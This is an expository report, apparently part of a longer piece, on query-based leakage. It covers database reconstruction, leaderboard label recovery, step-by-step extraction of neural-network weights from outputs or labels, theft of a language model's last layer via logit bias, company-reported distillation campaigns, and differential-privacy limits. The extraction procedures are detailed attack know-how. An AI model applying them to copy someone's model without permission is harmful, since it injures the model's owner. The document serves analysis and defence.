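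This follows from counting the two kinds of error separately. On the subset of positions where the true bit is 1 and the asker's bit is 0, the true count is the size of the subset and the asker's count is zero. Both counts are within E of the database's answer for that subset, so it has at most 2E members. The same is true of the positions where the true bit is 0 and the asker's bit is 1, so the asker makes at most 4E errors in total. With 1,000 hidden results and answers accurate to within 10, the asker recovers at least 960 of them.

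Asking about every subset of 1,000 items is impossible, since there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰. But Dinur and Nissim also proved that if the errors are much smaller than √n, about n(log n)² random subsets are enough to recover nearly all the bits with a feasible amount of computing. The asker uses linear programming to find numbers between 0 and 1 that fit all the answers, then rounds each one to 0 or 1. For 10,000 hidden results, √n is 100, so errors of a few items in counts around 5,000 would give little protection against someone who can ask enough questions. Larger errors can protect the results, but they make the totals less useful.

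In machine-learning competitions, competitors submit predictions for a test set whose correct labels are hidden, and a public leaderboard shows each submission's score. If the score is the share of correct predictions, a competitor can learn an item's label by changing one yes-or-no prediction, resubmitting, and seeing whether the score rises or falls.

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt pointed out in 2015 that a competitor can beat chance by combining random submissions according to their scores. For example, suppose the competitor submits 100 sets of coin-flip guesses for 1,000 hidden yes-or-no labels, reverses each set that scored below 50%, and takes a majority vote of all 100 for each item. The vote will match about 60% of the labels, though the competitor has never looked at the data.

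In 2017, Jacob Whitehill carried out a much stronger attack on a real competition, a contest on the website Kaggle to classify medical images for cervical cancer screening. The contest used log loss, which penalises competitors for giving low probabilities to the correct labels. Whitehill submitted neutral probabilities for most images and unequal ones for a small batch, chosen so that every possible combination of labels in the batch would produce a different score. Each score therefore revealed the labels of the whole batch. By repeating this, he recovered every label in the test set, reached a log loss of 0.00000 and ranked fourth out of 848 in the contest's first stage, without training a classifier.

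## How many queries have real attacks on small neural networks needed?

Researchers who could see a neural network's exact numerical output recovered about 100,000 parameters with about 3 million queries in 2020. In September 2026, researchers used about 106 billion queries to recover about 14,000 parameters from a network when they could see only the label it chose. A rival that receives only verdicts has much the same access as the 2026 researchers had.

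Both groups were after functional equivalence, or something close to it, which takes far more queries than a copy of similar accuracy.

### Finding weights from exact outputs

*Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis et al., 2025) traces the recent interest in these attacks to 2016, when Florian Tramèr and his co-authors copied models that companies offered as online services. The services returned a precise confidence score with each label, and a simple model can be copied from a few such scores. A logistic regression model, for example, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability p. Computing log(p/(1−p)) recovers the total, so each query gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and constant. Copying a model with 100 inputs therefore takes 101 queries.

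A ReLU neural network behaves like a linear formula within each small region of its input. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and switches on only if the result is positive. As an input changes, the network's output changes at a steady rate until a neuron switches on or off, when the rate changes abruptly. Suppose a network with one input x outputs 0 when x is below 3 and 2x − 6 when it is above. An attacker who finds the bend at 3 and the slope of 2 beyond it can work out that the weight is 2 and the bias is −6.

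In a network with hundreds of inputs, the points where a first-layer neuron switches form a flat surface. The neuron's weights determine how the surface tilts, and its bias determines where the surface lies. In 2020, Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Ilya Mironov crossed such surfaces and measured how the slope of the network's output changed in each input direction. Only one neuron switched at each crossing, so the changes were proportional to its weights and gave the attackers its "signature", the weights up to an unknown multiplier. They still needed the multiplier's sign, which shows on which side of the surface the neuron is active, but not its size, because rescaling leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Once they had the whole first layer, they could calculate its output for any input and attack the second layer in the same way.

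Their largest target took 2^21.5 queries (about 3 million) and less than an hour of computing. They had to find the signs by trying up to 2ⁿ combinations for a layer of n neurons, which limited the attack to networks with very few layers.

In 2024, Isaac Canales-Martínez and co-authors found a much faster way to recover signs. They reported extracting 1.2 million parameters from a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, but they assumed they already had the signatures. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* then found that recovering signatures was the main practical obstacle, and its attack failed beyond the third layer.

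Liu and colleagues explain that in deep layers, attackers often have too few independent equations to determine a signature, and bends caused by later layers can be mistaken for bends in the layer under attack. After correcting both problems, they ran what they describe as the first complete attack in polynomial time, meaning the work grows as a fixed power of the network's size instead of doubling with each extra neuron. Their targets had eight hidden layers of 8 or 16 neurons and one numerical output. On the networks with 8 neurons per layer, they recovered almost all the weights, and the copy's output was within 0.036% of the original's on 73% of the input space. This attack reached the same depth as the 2024 demonstration, but in layers 32 times narrower.

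### Working from labels alone

In 1991, Eric Baum gave a method for hard-label extraction that provably worked for networks of up to four neurons. In 2024, Yi Chen and co-authors recovered the parameters of ReLU networks, also with at most four neurons, from labels. The number of queries they needed grew only polynomially, but their computing time grew exponentially because they too had to try every combination of signs.

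A label does not reveal the slopes. As an attacker moves through the input space, the label can stay "dog" while one neuron after another switches, and it changes only at the decision boundary. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024) get around this in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* by following the decision boundary, which bends wherever a neuron switches.

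A toy classifier with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, shows how an attacker can locate a neuron from labels alone. The classifier has one neuron, which outputs x₁ − 2 when that is positive and 0 otherwise. It answers "cat" if x₂ is below the neuron's output, "bird" if x₂ is more than 5 above it, and "dog" in between. The attacker fixes x₁ and uses binary search on x₂ to find where "cat" turns into "dog", then repeats this for other values of x₁. The boundary is at x₂ = 0 when x₁ is 0 or 1, at 1 when x₁ is 3, and at 2 when x₁ is 4. These points lie on two straight lines that meet at x₁ = 2, x₂ = 0, so a neuron must switch there. The boundary between "dog" and "bird" bends at x₁ = 2, x₂ = 5. The line through the two bends is x₁ = 2, so the attacker knows that the neuron switches at x₁ = 2 and does not depend on x₂.

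Carlini and colleagues do the same in higher dimensions:

1. Choose two random inputs with different labels and halve the distance between them until the label change is located very precisely.
2. Step away in a random direction and find the boundary again nearby. The two points give a direction along the boundary.
3. Move in that direction until the boundary departs from the straight line. The point of departure is a bend.
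4. Measure the boundary's tilt on each side of the bend. To do this, nudge the input along one coordinate and search for the change in another coordinate that brings it back to the boundary, then repeat for every coordinate.
5. Calculate where the two flat pieces intersect. All the points they share lie on the neuron's switching surface.

In three dimensions, step 5 gives a line that lies in the switching surface, but the surface could still be at any angle around that line. A second bend from the same neuron gives another line, and the two lines together fix the surface. Two random lines in space almost never lie in the same plane, so when two do, they probably come from the same neuron. The attacker can therefore sort the bends by neuron.

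The attack infers each neuron's sign by comparing the lengths of the flat pieces of the boundary on either side of a bend. Each piece ends where some other neuron switches. When the target neuron is on, it passes changes to later layers, so later neurons tend to switch sooner and the flat piece tends to be shorter. In the experiments, later neurons changed only about 1.2 times as fast on the active side, so the attack takes a vote among roughly 100 to 1,000 bends for each neuron.

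### What the million-parameter result showed

Carlini and colleagues tested these techniques on a classifier of small colour photographs with 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 parameters. They report recovering the correct sign for every neuron and signatures usually accurate to 18 bits or more. Signature recovery took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine, and sign recovery took about 8.5 hours.

The test took shortcuts unavailable to an outside attacker. Carlini and colleagues calculated the boundary's tilt from the network's own weights, and when they attacked a layer they assumed perfect knowledge of the layers before it. They also left out the time needed to sort the bends by neuron, which they thought would take weeks without further optimisation. The experiment therefore supports the individual techniques but gives no total query count.

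The deeper layers needed up to millions of bends. With 3,072 inputs, measuring the tilt on both sides of one bend takes about 6,000 binary searches. At 40 queries each, the searches for a million bends would take roughly 250 billion queries.

Sorting the bends was also a serious obstacle. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, estimate that the original method would have taken about 826,000 hours, or 94 years, on their equipment to sort 100,000 bends for this network's first layer. A faster test for whether two bends share a neuron reduced the work on the layer to about six hours. They too used the network's internal values to find the bends.

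### Neurons that never switch off

The approach depends on seeing neurons switch, and some hardly ever do. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) argue in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that this undermines the claim that the attack is polynomial. Carlini and colleagues assume that an attacker can find bends for any neuron with a reasonable number of queries. But Ito et al. found that in trained networks, as depth increases, it takes exponentially many queries to make some neurons switch even once.

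The attacker can ignore a neuron that is always off, because it contributes nothing to the output, but not one that is always on, because it contributes to everything after it. If a neuron stays on for every reachable input, even an unlimited number of queries won't reveal its switching surface.

Their solution, cross-layer extraction, works because an always-on neuron computes a linear function. Its weights merge with those of the next layer, and bends in that layer reveal the combined values. The copy may not have the original weights, but it gives the same outputs as long as the neuron stays on.

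That condition could matter a great deal to a rival looking for one rare and important behaviour. A neuron that switches off only on a secret trigger resembles a password model, and a copy that treats the neuron as always on could be right on almost every input but wrong on the trigger.

### A complete attack on trained networks

In September 2026, Ito, Miura and Todo carried out the whole attack using only labels from trained networks (*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*). They believe it is the first such demonstration on deep ReLU networks. Carlini and colleagues had added a complete attack to an updated version of their paper, but it targeted an artificial network of three 32-neuron layers. The network's weights were orthogonal, and its biases kept each neuron on for about half of the sampled inputs. Both features make signs much easier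 to recover.

The main advance is finding signs without further queries. When a neuron is off, the boundary's tilt depends only on the other neurons. When it is on, its own weights also affect the tilt. In the toy classifier, the boundary is level where the neuron is off and slopes where it is on. In real networks, many neurons affect the tilt at once, so the method compares the neuron's signature with the tilts on both sides of many bends and picks the side where the alignment varies more. It also corrects for weights that cluster in similar directions, as they often do after training.

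In a test on a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, this method found 506 of 510 signs in layers two to five from 50 bends per neuron. A further check corrected the remaining four. The older method, which measures distances, found 337 of the 510 from the same bends. Both methods received error-free signatures and earlier layers, so the comparison tests only sign recovery.

The complete attack had to work without that help. In deep layers, a group of bends can appear to come from one neuron when it comes from a later layer or from a flat piece of the decision boundary. Ito and colleagues tested doubtful signatures by checking whether the boundary bent where they predicted. They recovered missing weights by searching for more informative bends or by using cross-layer extraction.

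One attack was tested on four networks, two trained on handwritten digits and two on images of clothing. Each had 784 inputs, ten possible labels, and four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. The attack needed about 2^32.3 queries (5.3 billion) for each four-layer network and 2^36.6 (106 billion) for each six-layer one. After the queries, recovering the four-layer digit network took only about two minutes of computing.

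The attack recovered every neuron except a few in the six-layer networks that were never on, or were on for at most 1% of random inputs. The copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 inputs. These inputs were random noise, and agreement can depend heavily on the kind of input. For example, a neuron that is almost always off for noise might be on more often for pictures of shoes. The lowest agreement came from a four-layer network in which the attack recovered every neuron, so missing neurons don't explain it. Small numerical errors are a likelier cause.

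### How far the attacks are from the minimum

The four-layer network has 13,546 parameters, or 433,472 bits at 32 bits each. Each answer is one of ten labels and carries at most 3.32 bits, so by the counting bound about 130,500 answers could be enough in principle. The attack used about 40,000 times that many.

| Network | What the attacker sees | Minimum by counting | Queries used | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
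| One hidden layer of 128 neurons (2020) | 64-bit output | 50,300 | 3 million | 60 |
| Four hidden layers of 16 neurons (2026) | One of 10 labels | 130,500 | 5.3 billion | 40,000 |
| Six hidden layers of 16 neurons (2026) | One of 10 labels | 135,700 | 106 billion | 780,000 |

An attacker that can only submit inputs may be unable to reach the minimum, as with password models. But much of the gap comes from how the attack works. Ito and colleagues collected 20,000 bends for a network with 64 hidden neurons, or more than 300 per neuron, using about 266,000 queries per bend. Most of those queries measure the boundary's tilt in all 784 input directions on both sides of each bend.

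Many of those measurements are redundant. Once the attacker knows the weights of the 16 first-layer neurons, it knows that every tilt is a combination of those 16 sets of weights. In exact arithmetic, about 15 measurements would then determine a tilt instead of 783, or about 50 times fewer. The attack couldn't use this shortcut because it collected all its bends before recovering any layer. Rounding errors might offset some of the reduction, but a holder would be unwise to treat 5.3 billion as a safe number of answers. Ito and colleagues say that more efficient collection is an important direction for future work.

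The number of queries also depends little on the number of parameters. The six-layer network has only 4% more parameters than the four-layer one, but its attack used 20 times as many queries, because the researchers collected 400,000 bends instead of 20,000. They chose both numbers in advance, so fewer bends might have been enough. But attackers need more queries to find rare combinations of neurons in deeper networks, and the counting bound doesn't include those extra queries.

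A holder that answers 1,000 queries a second would take about two months to supply 5.3 billion labels and more than three years to supply 106 billion.

### What the attacker has to know and control

The September 2026 attack relies on four standard assumptions. The attacker knows the number of layers and neurons and can submit any input. The target is a fully connected ReLU network, meaning each neuron receives every output of the previous layer, and it runs in high-precision arithmetic.

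An asker will often know the architecture, since most proof systems for machine learning publish it. The holder can more easily restrict the inputs than hide the architecture. The attack relies on inputs that look nothing like photographs and differ from one another by tiny fractions, so accepting only images with 256 brightness levels per pixel would block those fine steps. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1993 that, when someone else chooses the inputs, it is NP-complete to decide whether any three-neuron network fits a list of inputs and answers. Their neurons had an on/off output instead of a ReLU, and the result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular network is safe.

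High precision matters for the same reason. Each binary search locates a boundary that the network's arithmetic must represent accurately. Most proof systems run an integer version of the model, and coarse rounding would turn the smooth boundary into small steps that the attacker could mistake for bends.

Attacks published in 2026 work on more types of network. Chen and colleagues extended hard-label extraction to convolutional networks with max-pooling, which slide small sets of weights, called kernels, across an image and keep only the strongest response in each neighbourhood. Another team had already attacked convolutional networks that average the responses instead. Because the same kernel operates at every position, bends from different neurons can reveal the same weights, so Chen and colleagues group the bends by kernel. They recovered both convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a classic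 image classifier, which contain only about 2,600 parameters, with about 2.1 billion queries in under 13 hours.

They had less success with a fully connected network of four 64-neuron layers. Recovering the first layer's signatures took about 21 million queries, and recovering the second layer's took about 1.8 billion. For the third layer, they recovered 26 of the 64 signatures with about 4.9 billion queries.

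### Labels on chosen inputs and verdicts on properties

Some verdicts are hard labels. If the rival can describe any situation in exact numbers and ask whether the holder's agent would give in, it has the same access as these attackers, except that each answer carries at most 1 bit instead of 3.32, because only two answers are possible.

A verdict on an abstract property is different because it covers the whole model. An extraction attack repeats a question with tiny changes until the answer flips. A question like "Does your model ever break a promise of this kind?" has no slightly shifted version, and repeating it reveals nothing new. If both sides agree in advance on fifty such questions, the answers can reveal at most 50 of the 433,472 bits in even the four-layer network.

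If the rival can write its own properties, though, it may need far fewer verdicts than labels. It could ask for the weights bit by bit and recover the whole four-layer network from 433,472 yes-or-no answers, about 12,000 times fewer than the label attack used. It could also find out with a single question whether any input switches a certain neuron off, which an attacker with labels might never discover if the neuron is almost always on.

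When a property contains an adjustable number, such as the size of a threat, there is again a boundary to find. The rival can find the capitulation threshold by repeatedly halving the range it could lie in. If the rival can also adjust the situation in small steps, it can follow the threshold as it moves and look for bends.

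## How much of a large language model has been copied through queries?

Researchers have used queries to copy one layer of weights from commercial language models, with the owner's permission. Competitors may have copied far more of what such models can do. AI companies accuse rivals of collecting millions of replies as training data, but there is no known independent measure of how much ability the rivals gained.

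*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) explains why the attacks that recovered small ReLU networks don't work on language models. A language model reads tokens (words and pieces of words), so an attacker can't change an input by a tiny amount to find where the output's slope changes. The model also uses activation functions other than ReLU, and components the attacks can't handle, such as attention, which combines information from different tokens. Its interface returns rounded numbers, and it is far larger than any network those attacks have recovered. Carlini and colleagues therefore started with the model's last layer.

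### Reading off the last layer

After a language model processes a prompt, it holds a list of h numbers, where h is its hidden width. Its last layer is a table of weights with h columns and one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying this table by the list gives every token a score, called a logit, and the model converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the width. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, the last layer turns 4,096 numbers into 32,000 scores.

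The scores therefore can't vary freely. For example, a tiny model might have a width of 2, a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, and weights that always make C's score the sum of the other two. Three prompts might give the scores (1, 2, 3), (4, 0, 4) and (2, 5, 7). The third list adds no new information, because it equals 2.5 × (1, 2, 3) − 0.125 × (4, 0, 4). Every further list will also be a combination of the first two, so the attacker learns that the width is 2 and how C's score depends on the others, which is a fact about the weights.

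With a real model, the attacker collects the score lists for more than h random prompts and counts how many are independent of one another. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model, the count rose with each new prompt until it leveled off at 2,048, the model's width. On GPT-2 Small, the attack gave a width of 757 instead of the official 768, and Carlini and colleagues found that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

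The same lists reveal the table of weights, except for how its columns are mixed together. If the earlier layers produced differently mixed numbers and the last layer undid the mixing, the output would be the same. As with the rescaling of ReLU units, no number of queries can remove all of this ambiguity. Companies typically store the weights of large models in 4 or 8 bits, which could in principle identify the mixture, because only one would put every weight on a permitted value. Finding it is NP-hard in general, though particular cases may be easier.

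The last layer also contains only a small share of a model's weights. In the LLaMA model above, it has about 131 million weights, or 1.9% of the total. In the 65-billion-parameter version, which is 8,192 wide, the share is 0.4%.

### What it cost on OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues knew of no commercial provider that showed users the full list of scores. OpenAI's interface showed probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens through a setting called logit bias. By raising four tokens at a time into the top five, the researchers could compare each with a fixed fifth token, so every query yielded four scores. Ada, one of OpenAI's smaller models, had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and a width of 1,024, so there were about 51 million scores to collect, or around 13 million queries.

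| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Queries for the whole layer | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | under 20 million | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | under 40 million | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | under 400 million (estimate) | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | under 400 million (estimate) | $8,000 (estimate) |

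Extracting the complete last layers of ada and babbage cost less than $20 in total. OpenAI had approved the tests in advance. It confirmed that every width the researchers found was correct, but asked them not to publish the widths of the GPT-3.5 models. The researchers didn't extract the last layers of those models, and they deleted the data they had collected.

OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. One defence Carlini and colleagues had suggested was to stop users from combining logit bias with visible probabilities. This makes the attack about ten times as expensive but doesn't prevent it, because an attacker who sees only the chosen token can adjust another token's bias to find the point at which the model chooses that token instead. The most precise version of this search took 3.7 queries per score, compared with 0.25 when the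 attacker could see probabilities.

Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for a copied last layer and no obvious way to copy the earlier layers, whose computations are nonlinear. Finlayson and co-authors discovered the same weakness at about the same time.

### A theorem about whole models

Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, prove that queries can copy an entire language model if the model is simple enough. In their setting, a user submits any opening text and receives one random continuation. If the model has "rank" S, the user can build a close copy with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with S, the vocabulary size, the text length and the desired accuracy.

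Rank here describes the probabilities of whole continuations, unlike the hidden width, which limits the scores for a single next token. After any opening, the model gives each possible continuation a probability. If the model has rank S, the asker can choose S reference openings of each length and write the probabilities after any other opening of that length as a weighted sum of the probabilities after those S. A hidden Markov model, which moves at random among S internal states and emits tokens according to its current state, has rank at most S.

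The copy stores the reference openings, the probability of each next token after them, and the weights needed to move from one set of reference openings to the next. It can then write text one token at a time by updating S numbers. Small errors in those numbers would compound as the text grew longer, so the copy solves an optimisation problem at each step to limit them. Earlier work by Kakade and co-authors needed an extra condition that only some low-rank models meet.

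The theorem is of little use for commercial models because their rank is probably enormous. Suppose a model will repeat any 20 binary digits it reads. Each of the 1,048,576 possible strings leads to a different continuation, and none is a weighted sum of the others, so the rank is at least 1,048,576. A model that can repeat any 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has a rank of at least 10¹⁰⁰, and current language models can do this almost without error. A number of queries polynomial in that rank is far too many to make.

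Even at low rank, a close copy can miss a secret trigger. For example, a model that writes 20 random binary digits, then "break" if they match a password and "keep" otherwise, has a rank of only 2. A copy that always writes "keep" is nearly perfect by Liu and Moitra's measure of closeness.

### Copying ability without the weights

A competitor can build a useful model without the original weights through distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can differ from the teacher in size and design. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but they dispute whether competitors may do so without permission.

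Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024), in *Can't Hide Behind the API*, measured how well distillation works on commercial embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a search engine can find passages similar to a question. They collected these numbers for up to 8.7 million texts and used them to train student models that started from BERT, a public language model. They put the cost of matching the commercial models' search quality at under $300. On questions like those in the training data, Cohere's model scored 71.1 on a standard measure of search quality and the larger student model scored 71.8. On other subjects, Cohere's model scored 52.8 and the student scored 47.1, about a tenth lower.

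Part of that quality may not have come from the teacher. Tamber and colleagues point out that other researchers had built embedding models from BERT that scored about as well as the commercial ones. A student's final score therefore doesn't show how much it learned from the teacher unless someone also trains the same student without the teacher's outputs.

### The campaigns that companies report

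In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed roughly four-fifths of the exchanges to one of the companies, MiniMax.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the company sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
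| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding by agents, tool use |

Anthropic says it caught MiniMax's distillation campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Google counted more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini models in a single campaign, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

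In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made a wider accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to Anthropic's list. They say the six companies have extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from American models since at least late 2024. They report that Moonshot took software engineering and mathematical ability, among other things, and that Alibaba sought skills such as customer-service dialogue. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

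Some of the agencies' details are inconsistent. They say that DeepSeek collected data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, and they list GPT-5 among the sources. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after that period ended. DeepSeek had released the original R1 in early 2025, so GPT-5's replies can't have been used to train it.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) described attempts since July to extract something narrower, its models' "protected reasoning", the normally hidden record a model generates while working through a task. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI logged 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users. It gave no success rate, as Tom's Hardware noted in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI later linked related activity to more than 15,000 users. It attributed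 a core group to people associated with Moonshot but was unsure whether one actor was behind all the activity, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, observed that the company offered no hard evidence for the attribution.

### What the accused say, and what is missing

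Moonshot denied in July that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the US allegations on 9 September, as eSecurity Planet reported in *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The ministry said the allegations lacked factual and legal grounds and that distillation is a widely used, neutral technique. Sources in the Chinese industry attribute part of their companies' progress to better algorithms and model designs, according to Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*, a Romanian summary of a Reuters investigation.

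All the counts of exchanges and accounts come from the accusers, who have an interest in the outcome. Anthropic, for instance, cites its findings to support export controls on advanced chips. In October, IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) covered a new allegation, from anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra's outputs for their latest models. It noted that no independent party had published server logs, account records or training data to establish the alleged campaigns. Such records could confirm the number of replies, but measuring how much ability a student model gained from those replies would also require comparing it with the same model trained without them.

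A company that distils a model may not know how much it has copied either. According to IT之家's *字节朱文佳回应“Seed 为何不蒸馏”* (2026), Zhu Wenjia of ByteDance said that a few "T" of good distilled data, apparently meaning trillions of tokens, would quickly make a model much more capable, but that the company's Seed team could then no longer tell how good its own earlier training had been. Zhu gave this as a reason why the team doesn't distil.

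If each exchange in the campaigns averaged 1,000 tokens, Anthropic's 16 million exchanges would total 16 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the amount Zhu described. Either Claude's replies supplied only a small part of a dataset like that, or they were far more useful per token than typical distilled data.

### What hidden reasoning adds

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes a controlled internal study of how cybersecurity ability passes from a teacher model to a student. Every training run began with the same pretrained student. In some runs, the student learned from what users normally see (final answers, summaries of the reasoning and the teacher's use of tools). In others, it also saw the teacher's exact reasoning.

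After the initial fine-tuning, the student that saw the exact reasoning usually did better. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, then narrowed its advantage. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that it then led only at the largest amount of computation tested, and that the other student did better with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* specifies that this is computation used while answering. The accuser ran the study, which covers only cybersecurity, but the results suggest that a teacher's visible replies can teach a student much of what the hidden reasoning would.

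OpenAI says its simulated attempts to recover hidden reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. But hiding the reasoning gives a provider only limited protection, because every customer still receives the visible replies that the company sells.

### Long replies and one-bit verdicts

A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry up to 16.6 bits, so a 500-token reply can carry about 8,300 bits. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, so a thousand verdicts can carry no more information than about 60 tokens of text. By this measure, verification seems harmless compared with ordinary commercial access.

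The campaigns are not a sound basis for setting a safe number of verdicts. At 500 tokens each, 16 million replies could carry about 130 billion bits, but a rival may not need 130 billion verdicts to do similar damage.

Real replies contain far less information than the 8,300-bit ceiling. If the student already assigns a probability of one half to each token the teacher chooses, the reply provides only 500 bits of new information. Some of that information is unrelated to the model. A reply of 500 random digits contains about 1,660 bits, but if the digits come from the random numbers that the provider uses to pick each token, they reveal almost nothing about the weights.

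Bits also don't measure ability. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, a student's ability depends partly on how many outputs its developer obtains and partly on the computing power available for training. The student's ability before this training matters too. Mediafax reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model into 10,750 training examples for Qwen2.5-72B, an Alibaba model with 72 billion parameters. Even if each answer had been 10,000 tokens long and carried the maximum number of bits, the answers together would have contained less than 0.3% as many bits as Qwen's weights, stored at 4 bits each. Such training can only adjust a model that already has most of what it needs.

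Short answers can also pass on ability to a student model. In some of the exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek, Claude was asked to grade answers against a rubric so that the grades could serve as rewards in training. A pass or fail is at most one bit, but it shows whether a piece of the student's own work was good, and the student can produce as much work as the holder is willing to grade. A verdict of the same length about the holder's model, such as whether it ever breaks a certain kind of promise, can pass on far less ability because it gives the student nothing to practise on.

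The campaign totals also count the replies the accused companies collected, and the companies may have needed many more or many fewer. A rival that wants only the capitulation threshold could learn it from ten verdicts, while 16 million replies about coding might reveal nothing about it.

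## Does adding noise to the answers cap the total leakage?

A holder can make each verdict reveal less by randomly giving some wrong ones. Differential privacy measures how much protection such noise gives and has exact rules for adding up the loss over many answers. Under those rules, noise slows the leakage but never stops it. The errors also mislead an honest asker about as much as one trying to copy the model.

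### A verdict with a random error

The method predates the theory. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner suggested that people might answer embarrassing survey questions more honestly if a random device, hidden from the interviewer, sometimes in effect reversed their answers. A "yes" then proves little about any one person, but the researcher knows how often the device reverses answers and can still estimate the share of people whose true answer is yes.

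In the modern version, randomised response, the holder gives the true verdict with probability

e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

and the opposite verdict otherwise. The number ε (epsilon) sets the amount of noise. At ε = 0 the verdict is a coin toss. It is right 52.5% of the time at ε = 0.1, 73% of the time at ε = 1 and 95% of the time at ε = 3.

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the general theory in 2006. Huang, Zhou and Liao (2020), in *Unexpected Information Leakage of Differential Privacy Due to Linear Property of Queries*, give the usual definition. A random mechanism M is ε-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring databases D and D′ and any set S of possible outputs,

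P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

Neighbouring databases normally differ in one record. Here D and D′ are two possible secrets, and the holder has to decide which pairs of secrets count as neighbours. One answer can change the asker's odds between two neighbours by a factor of at most e^ε, whatever the asker already believes. Randomised response at ε = 0.1 just meets this condition, since 52.5% divided by 47.5% is about 1.105, or e^0.1. The guarantee doesn't depend on the asker's computing power.

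A common looser version adds a small number δ to the right-hand side, which lets the inequality fail slightly. The rules for adding up the leakage from many answers can then be much more favourable to the holder. *Mitigating Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack on Regression Models with High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses this version for its defence.

### Adding up the cost of many answers

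Under the basic composition rule, the ε values add up, so the total for k answers at ε each is kε. The rule holds even if the asker chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers.

Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan proved a better rule in 2010. Apart from a probability of δ, the total is at most

ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

The total is smaller because noisy answers partly cancel out. Some point the asker towards the truth and others away from it, so most of the apparent evidence is random and grows only with the square root of k, the number of answers. But the answers lean slightly towards the truth on average, and the evidence from that lean grows in proportion to k, so with enough answers it exceeds the random part.

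In 2015 Peter Kairouz, Sewoong Oh and Pramod Viswanath found the smallest limit on total leakage that holds for all ε-private answers. They showed that k such answers never leak more in total than k randomised responses, so the limit is the most that k randomised responses can leak. The table compares the three rules for answers at ε = 0.1, with δ set at one in a million.

| Number of answers | Basic rule | Advanced rule | Optimal rule |
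|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 158 | 97 |

With these settings, the basic rule gives a smaller total than the advanced rule for up to 34 answers.

A total of 4.8 is already weak protection in the worst case, because the odds can change by a factor of about 120, enough to make an undecided asker 99% sure. The typical loss is much smaller. An asker that repeats one question 100 times and follows the majority will be right about 69% of the time. After 10,000 repetitions, though, it will almost never be wrong, regardless of the accounting rule used.

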